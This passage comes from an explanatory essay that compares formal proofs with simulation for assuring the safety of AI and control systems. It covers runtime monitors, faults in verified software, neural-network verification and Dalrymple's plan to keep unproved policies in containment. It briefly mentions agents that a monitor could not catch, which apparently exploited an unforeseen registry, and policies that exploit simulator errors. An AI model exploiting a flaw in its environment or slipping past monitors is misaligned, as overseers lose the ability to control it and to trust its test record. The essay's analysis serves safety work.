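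There is a simple defence, which is to give the tools something that ought to fail. Fonseca and colleagues recommend asking the verifier to accept deliberately wrong programs before relying on it. They also tried breaking a verified program on purpose. By changing seven lines, they disabled the part that stops the system from carrying out the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. The specification had never required that part. (The developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a fault.)

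### Comparing runs with logs

Simulation has the advantage of producing runs that people can compare with records of real ones. If simulated cars take 25 metres to stop and real cars in the logs take 28, the model needs correcting. A proof produces only a derivation, which can't be compared with logs.

But someone who has a proof about a model can often also run the model and compare it with the real system. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI programs are allowed to do. Its developers proved theorems about a formal specification of the system, then gave the specification and the running software the same random inputs. Within the first 188 inputs, the comparison exposed a defect in the software that earlier tests had missed. The developers report no disagreements on over 70,000 inputs. By the 3/N bound, the specification and the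 software therefore disagree on fewer than about 4 in 100,000 inputs of the kind they generated. This estimates how often the model differs from the real software, but it doesn't cover the software's surroundings.

Logs of physical surroundings contain only what has already happened, usually under an older policy. A model can match a million logged journeys and still be wrong about a kind of skid that occurs in none of them. Comparing a model with logs is therefore a good way to find its common errors, but it tends to miss rare ones, just as random testing tends to miss rare harm.

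### Watching the assumptions in use

A proof also shows which assumptions its conclusion depends on. For example, the certificate for the hazard level assumes only that the probability of the level rising never exceeds 0.1. The result of a set of simulations without failures depends on everything in the simulator, and the tester can't tell which parts mattered.

Engineers can turn a list of assumptions into a program that checks them while the system is in use. Fulton and Platzer describe a method called ModelPlex, which derives such a *monitor* from the model and proves it correct. At each step, the monitor checks whether the sensor readings fit the model. In the braking example, the car's speed should fall from 20 metres per second to between 19.0 and 19.4 in the first tenth of a second of braking. If a slippery road halves the normal rate of slowing, the speed will be 19.6, and the monitor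 will raise an alarm.

The monitor detects the problem almost immediately, but too late to prevent a collision. A car that starts braking 33.3 metres from the obstacle, as the proof requires, needs 50 metres to stop on this road, so it will hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h. Fulton and Platzer note that once the world has departed from the model, the guarantee no longer holds unless there is a limit on how far it can depart.

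One method for systems that learn by trial and error uses a monitor to check whether the world matches the model. While the monitor finds a match, the system may take only actions that the proof covers. When the match fails, that restriction no longer makes sense, so the system may take any action, but it earns a reward for returning to situations where the model's predictions are correct. In experiments, this brought the system back quickly, though there is no proof that it always will.

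*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes switching to a simpler, more cautious controller when the monitor raises an alarm. In one version, the advanced controller may act only while the simple one could still bring the system to safety. This helps if the simple controller depends on fewer assumptions. On the slippery road, however, both controllers would rely on the same brakes, so an error in the model of braking would affect both.

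A monitor can also check only what its sensors measure, so it could have caught the July agents only if someone had already suspected the registry.

### What went wrong in verified software

Several verified programs have been in use long enough for us to see what can still fail after a proof. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified *distributed systems*, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on changes. They found 16 faults, none of them in the protocols the computers use to reach agreement, which were the main subject of the proofs.

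Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had earlier tested compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. An output that differed from the others was probably wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 faults in 11 compilers. One of them, CompCert, comes with a proof that most of its translation steps preserve the program's meaning.

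| Where the faults were | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Proved algorithms | 0 | 0 |
| Specification or formal model | 2 | 2 |
| Unproved code around the proved part | 11 | 6 |
| Verification tools | 3 | Not examined |

(Yang and colleagues also mention a handful of crashes in CompCert, without giving their causes.)

The 11 faults in the middle of the table were all in or around the *shim layer*, which connects the proved code to the operating system and the network. Most came from false assumptions about the system's environment. Verdi's developers assumed that a user's request would always arrive in one piece, so the server crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar's developers assumed that messages between servers would never get lost or arrive twice, but sent them by a method that allows both. They replied that their guarantee held if the network behaved as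 the proof assumed. This was true, but it didn't help users whose network behaved differently.

One of Verdi's faults was in code that a program generated directly from the proved version. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another would run out of stack memory while listing the requests the first had missed, and crash. The proof didn't rule out this crash because it was about a mathematical function, which has no memory limit.

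In CompCert, all six faults in the unproved code were in an early stage that prepares programs for translation. The two faults in the model concerned the PowerPC processor. One of its instructions holds a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but CompCert produced instructions with numbers such as −44,432. The formal model of the processor didn't include this limit. In this case, the next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so no user received a faulty program.

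Later experience with CompCert has been similar. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the faults found by then. None was in the proved parts, and most were in the last stage, which writes out the processor's instructions. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions two operations that overwrote some of the processor's temporary storage, although the formal model showed that storage as unchanged. A proof about the surrounding code could therefore rely on values that no longer existed.

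The tests that found the faults in these studies ran real programs on real machines. Simulations in the developers' own models would have missed the model errors just as the proofs did. In Verdi's model of the network, requests always arrive whole, so a billion simulated requests would all have arrived whole. *Keel* (2026), which presents a proof checker for use inside the Linux operating system, uses random testing to check the assumptions behind its proof. The tests can't add anything to the proof itself, but they can check, for example, whether the compiled program behaves on real hardware as the formal model predicts.

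The same kind of testing works on the verification tools. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), random programs from Csmith led to the repair of fifty faults in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Frama-C also revealed that some of Csmith's programs broke the rules of C, which Csmith was supposed to prevent.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol faults in the three research prototypes with proofs, although they searched for them specifically. In a sample of 555 fault reports from one year for four distributed systems without proofs, they found 12 protocol faults, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the four systems were much larger and had far more users than the prototypes. The evidence from CompCert is stronger, because the same tests ran on all the compilers. Those tests found faults in the optimising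 stages of every other compiler but none in CompCert's. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the early stage, Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

Fonseca and colleagues explain this by redundancy. A mistake in the code is enough to make an ordinary program fail, but a proved part fails only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that happens to hide the one in the code.

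Since the remaining faults cluster at the edge of the proved part, developers can extend the proof to cover more of the system. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three distributed systems, and it was the only one with no faults in its shim layer. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that cover every response the model of the operating system allows and every arrangement of the program in memory, for all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. If the model allows a request to arrive in pieces, the proof has to cover that case. So far, the method handles only programs that do one thing at a time on one family of processors, and the model of the operating system still has to be correct.

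## What does a proof cost, and which models can bear one?

Running both methods on one world model, as Bak and Tran did with their drones, gives a controlled comparison but hides a disadvantage of proof. A simulator computes one run a step at a time, so its model can include rain, camera images and other drivers. A proof has to cover every step of every run, so engineers usually have to simplify the model before they can find one. In practice, they often choose between a proof about a crude model and a simulation of a richer one.

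### Proving a crude model or simulating a rich one

The harm a policy does in the world is at most the harm it does in a model plus the distance between the model and the world. Suppose a team can prove that a policy never does harm in a crude model at a distance of 0.02 from the world. The team can also simulate a million runs without harm in a rich model at a distance of 0.005, which puts the harm in that model below 3 in a million. The second row of the table swaps the distances.

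| Distance from the world | Bound from the proof | Bound from the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Crude model 0.02, rich model 0.005 | 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 | 0.000003 + 0.005 = 0.005003 |
| Crude model 0.005, rich model 0.02 | 0 + 0.005 = 0.005 | 0.000003 + 0.02 = 0.020003 |

The method with the better model outperforms the other by a factor of about four. Proving instead of simulating makes up for only 3 in a million of extra model error.

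It makes up for more when simulation is expensive. With only 100 clean runs, the simulation's bound in the first row would be 0.035, and the proof about the crude model would be the better choice. The proof also gains if the team picked the policy for its clean record, or if an attacker picks the inputs, because the figure of 3 in a million then no longer holds. (An attacker may exploit the crude model's errors too, in which case the 0.02 doesn't hold either.)

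For a proof that harm never happens, a crude model can easily be more accurate than a simulator with realistic graphics but slightly wrong tyre physics, because the only errors that matter are those where the world does something the model doesn't allow. Fulton and Platzer's braking model contains one car, one obstacle and a range of possible disturbances. If real disturbances stay within that range on 99.5% of drives, and the rest of the model is right, at most 0.5% of drives can end in a crash, however much detail the model leaves out.

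The team needs real-world recordings to find out which case it is in. Human drivers can supply these without putting the new policy on the road. If 600 recorded drives all stay within the range of disturbances, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of such drives leave it.

The rich simulator is harder to check because it allows almost anything, and its errors are in how often things happen. The team could mix real and simulated runs in equal numbers and train a classifier to tell them apart. At a distance D, the best possible classifier is right (1 + D)/2 of the time, which is 50.25% for a distance of 0.005. Distinguishing that from guessing takes more than 100,000 runs. Even then, the classifier may fail because it is a poor classifier, so this test can reveal a bad simulator but can't confirm that a simulator is accurate.

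Both checks depend on how people drive, and a new policy may get into situations that people avoid. With little extra work, the team can also run the proved policy in the rich simulator and count the runs that break the crude model's assumptions. Such runs should be much more common than crashes, so they turn up early, and the team can see from them which assumption to widen.

### State explosion

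Models quickly become too big for exhaustive methods. A model with n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ states, so each extra fact doubles the number. Three hundred facts, which take as much memory as about 38 letters of text, give around 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers call this *state explosion*. Sampling avoids this problem because the 3/N bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

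Bak and Tran's longest proof took 32 minutes for two aircraft. Adding a second intruder to a simulation would mean moving just one more aircraft, but a proof would also have to cover that intruder's possible positions, speeds and headings. Even on their coarser grid, that would multiply the number of cells by more than 10,000, and a half-hour proof would take most of a year.

Proving a property doesn't always require checking every state, as the keypad's invariant showed. Engineers can also divide a system into parts. Ten parts with 30 bits each have 2³⁰⁰ states together, but each part alone has only about a billion. If someone proves that each part behaves properly as long as its neighbours do, the ten proofs can combine into one about the whole system. To do this, someone has to work out precisely what each part may assume about its neighbours.

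### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The policy is often a neural network, and nobody designed its parts separately. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple networks is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

The connection is fairly easy to see. A puzzle has variables that can be 0 (no) or 1 (yes), and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Most modern networks use *ReLU* neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron

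ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron for each clause, the outputs add up to 0 only if every clause holds. Inputs like 0.5 would be cheating, but ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so two more neurons per variable can detect them. Asking whether the network can ever output 0 on legitimate inputs is now the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every puzzle.

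This is a result about the worst case, and networks trained for ordinary tasks may be easier. An annual competition measures how much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied enormously in size:

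| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to one picture don't change the answer |
| Generator of road pictures | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| ACAS Xu drone advisories | 13,000 | 5 | Properties of a single advisory |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safety conditions hold in every state |

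People will quote the 138 million figure, and the size of network that proof methods can handle has grown quickly. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, reports that the best methods could handle a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But each problem about the largest classifier concerns only one picture and images close to it, and some change only a single pixel.

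The last row comes closest to a proof about a world model. Each network in that row combines a policy, the rules for how the system moves, and a learned certificate. The verifier has to show that every state the certificate accepts meets the safety constraints and that no step leaves the accepted states, as with the keypad's invariant. These networks are tens of thousands of times smaller than the classifier.

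Size isn't the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. One set of problems in the competition comes from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to prove things about. Width matters too. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained two networks to classify small pictures while resisting changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, and gave the winning tool 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures:

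| | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct with a proof | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower network | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network performs better but has fewer proofs. It may also be more robust, since it would reach 74.61% if every unfinished case turned out to be safe, compared with 72.62% for the narrower network. The narrower network is still the better choice for a buyer who insists on proofs.

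### Learned simulators

Developers of cars and robots can now also test their systems in learned simulators, which are neural networks that generate what a camera would see after each action. Simulating a run with such a network takes little computation compared with proving anything about it.

Proofs about learned models exist at a small scale. One set of problems in the competition reuses a network from earlier research, which joins an image generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs. Two give the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line. The other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, stand for everything else that can change the picture. A verifier can check the controller's output for every picture the generator can produce from a range of inputs. Such a proof covers one decision rather than a whole run, and it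 does not cover any real view of a taxiway that no setting of those two numbers would generate.

In another set, the proposers replaced a drone's equations of motion with a shallow learned network so that verifiers wouldn't have to handle sines and cosines. The whole problem has 275 parameters. In a third set, the proposers replaced most of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network. These changes, which Ladner and colleagues describe openly, are reasonable ways to build a benchmark, but each makes the model easier to verify by making it less like what people use.

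A video generator may draw thousands of random numbers for every frame. One standard way to tighten a proof is to cut the range of each input in half and check every combination separately. Four inputs give 16 combinations, while 1,000 random numbers in each of 300 frames give 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Verifiers have better ways to choose which inputs to divide, but they would need to leave nearly all of these undivided.

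It is also hard to specify what a proof about a video generator should prove. A commenter under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* suggests that this is why Dalrymple wants a world model that people can read, since nobody could formally verify a specification about a black box. In a readable model, "the car hits a pedestrian" is a statement about two positions, whereas in generated video it is a pattern of pixels that a tester needs another program to recognise.

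Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, raises a problem that affects both methods. A model trained on recordings may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but engineers need to know the causal effect of worse visibility on safety when everything else stays the same. Zou adds that such models usually come without stated operating assumptions or limits of their uncertainty. A proof has to start from those statements.

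### Safe policies that fail the proof

Sound methods save effort by calculating with ranges instead of exact values, and the ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both carry a car's speed, which lies between 0 and 10, and a third subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each neuron concludes that the answer lies between −10 and 10. If the specification requires an answer between −1 and 1, the proof fails even though the network is safe.

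Cutting the speed range into ten pieces fixes this, because the two values differ by at most 1 within each piece. If five separate inputs each need ten pieces, that makes 100,000 cases. Modern verifiers track some relationships between neurons and would avoid the problem in this particular example, but their estimates also widen from layer to layer. For the competition, Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool that computed such estimates without dividing anything. It found 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982, though it also took part in fewer problem sets.

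Simplifying the world model has a similar effect. The usual method, *abstraction*, groups states into cells and treats all the states in a cell alike. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a drop 10 metres from one end. It starts somewhere in the first 8 metres, and each step takes it half of the remaining distance to the 9-metre mark, so it never gets past 9. With cells 4 metres long, a robot between 4 and 8 can move to 8.5, which is in the cell from 8 to 12. That cell also contains the drop, so the proof fails. With cells 1 metre long, a robot between 8 and 9 stays in that cell, and the proof succeeds. The number of cells rises only from 3 to 12 in the corridor, but with six dimensions it would rise from 729 to about 3 million.

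A sceptic doubted Dalrymple's whole plan, arguing that a realistic model would have too many states to check and that simplifying it would make it less precise. Dalrymple answered that a verifier can compute sound bounds in finite time even for a model with a continuum of states. The bounds may be too loose to justify confidence in the policy, in which case the policy is never released from containment. He called this "a flop rather than a foom", meaning that the project fails by being useless rather than dangerous.

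Dalrymple's answer is correct about the proof but less reassuring about the people who commissioned it. A policy that does nothing is often easy to prove safe, and a company with a useful policy and no proof will be tempted to drop the proof requirement. The answer therefore relies on someone being able to enforce that requirement. Kolly and Segerie count this among the plan's weaknesses, since the major AI companies might have to agree to stop building larger models for a year or more while the work was done.

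### What chip designers do

Chip designers have long had to decide which parts of a system are worth a proof. They often prove small blocks correct and simulate the whole chip, using random inputs and inputs aimed at awkward cases.

A circuit that divides two 64-bit numbers is a good candidate for a proof. It has 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. In 2023, engineers reported that after they split the problem into cases, their tools proved such a divider correct in seven and a half hours. Processors contain many blocks like this, and the interactions between them cause state explosion.

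One participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay took these examples as a sign that people will have to rely on random and directed testing for advanced AI too. Others replied that the seven and a half hours are needed only once, that a hundred teams can prove a hundred blocks correct in parallel, and that each proved result can be assumed in proofs about larger blocks. They also thought that a chip's designers must already have reasons to believe the whole design works, and that AI systems could turn those reasons into formal proofs.

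The reply is persuasive for chips, because engineers decided what each block was for and wrote it down before building it. Nobody specified the parts of a trained network this way, so it has no ready-made blocks to prove correct and no engineer's reasoning to formalise.

### Testing in many simulated worlds

Kolly and Segerie describe an early version of Dalrymple's plan, in which AI systems would help write a formal model of the world from existing scientific knowledge, and people would check it line by line. A policy trained in this model would then need a proof. The model would include chemistry only where a robot was doing an experiment, because nobody can simulate a whole room molecule by molecule. They report that model checking for learned policies was still limited to simple environments, and they weren't sure it could scale up fast enough.

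One commenter thought that such a model would take nearer 60 years than 6. Another called the plan's rigour infeasible and suggested accepting less precise models, testing the AI system in a variety of simulated worlds, and checking whether its good behaviour depended on the world it was in. This commenter guessed that the approach might give about 80% confidence, while Dalrymple seemed to be aiming for more than 95%. Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, gave his own plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

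In ordinary simulation, one wrong number in the model affects every run. Varying the world helps with this. If a policy does no harm in 300 worlds drawn at random from some generator, we can be 95% confident that it does harm in fewer than 1% of the worlds the generator can make. A policy that had learned to exploit an error in one simulator would probably fail in many of the others.

But the real world doesn't come out of the generator, and the generated worlds may all lack the same thing. If the designers of the July environment had built 300 versions of it, they would probably have given every one a registry that only delivered packages. Dalrymple's plan has the same problem. It also uses many models, and it requires the policy to be acceptable in the worst of them. The two proposals therefore differ in the same way as the two people at the keypad, one of whom tries a sample of the possibilities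 while the other covers all of them. Covering every possibility is extremely hard when each one is a whole world, so testing in a sample of worlds looks like the proposal that somebody could carry out soon.

### What AI changes

Most estimates of the cost of proof assume that people do the work, but this assumption is becoming outdated. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the selection of a team to build specialised AI for Dalrymple's programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to think he would probably select nobody, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the required abilities. According to ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, this freed £18 million for tools.

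An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. But according to the thesis, the effort needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI will change this. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

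For physical systems with neural controllers, ARIA accepts that nobody may be able to find an ordinary proof. It hopes to use *neural certificates* instead, which do the same job as the function V for the hazard level but come from training. An AI system finds the certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. Checking a certificate is easier than finding one, but it still requires verifying a neural network over every state. The certificates in the 2026 competition had at most about 4,000 parameters and six dimensions.

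Stanley Bak, who helped organise the competition and co-wrote the drone study, entered a verifier called Vibecheck with Doug Wehbe. They had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second of thirteen, with 1,947 proofs to the winner's 1,982, ahead of tools that research groups had been developing for years.

Vibecheck had no recorded wrong answers. However, the organisers don't yet require verifiers to provide a proof that someone else can check, so they usually discover that a claimed proof is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. Like a clean test record, Vibecheck's record therefore doesn't rule out undetected errors. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require checkable proofs.

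The measurements are weaker for software that AI systems both write and verify. Emergence AI's *VCG* describes the company's own product, which turns a request in English into a Python program and attaches a machine-checked certificate in Dafny to each component it verifies. The product solved 94.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, on the first attempt. The best earlier system of this kind solved 77%, but Emergence AI acknowledges that the two used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new design contributed. HumanEval scores programs by running tests, so the 94.4% doesn't measure how many programs had a complete proof.

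As AI systems take over the search for proofs, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. ARIA expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to read closely, and is funding tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions to them. An AI system can rewrite a program in minutes, and after each rewrite someone has to check that the old specification still describes what the program should do.
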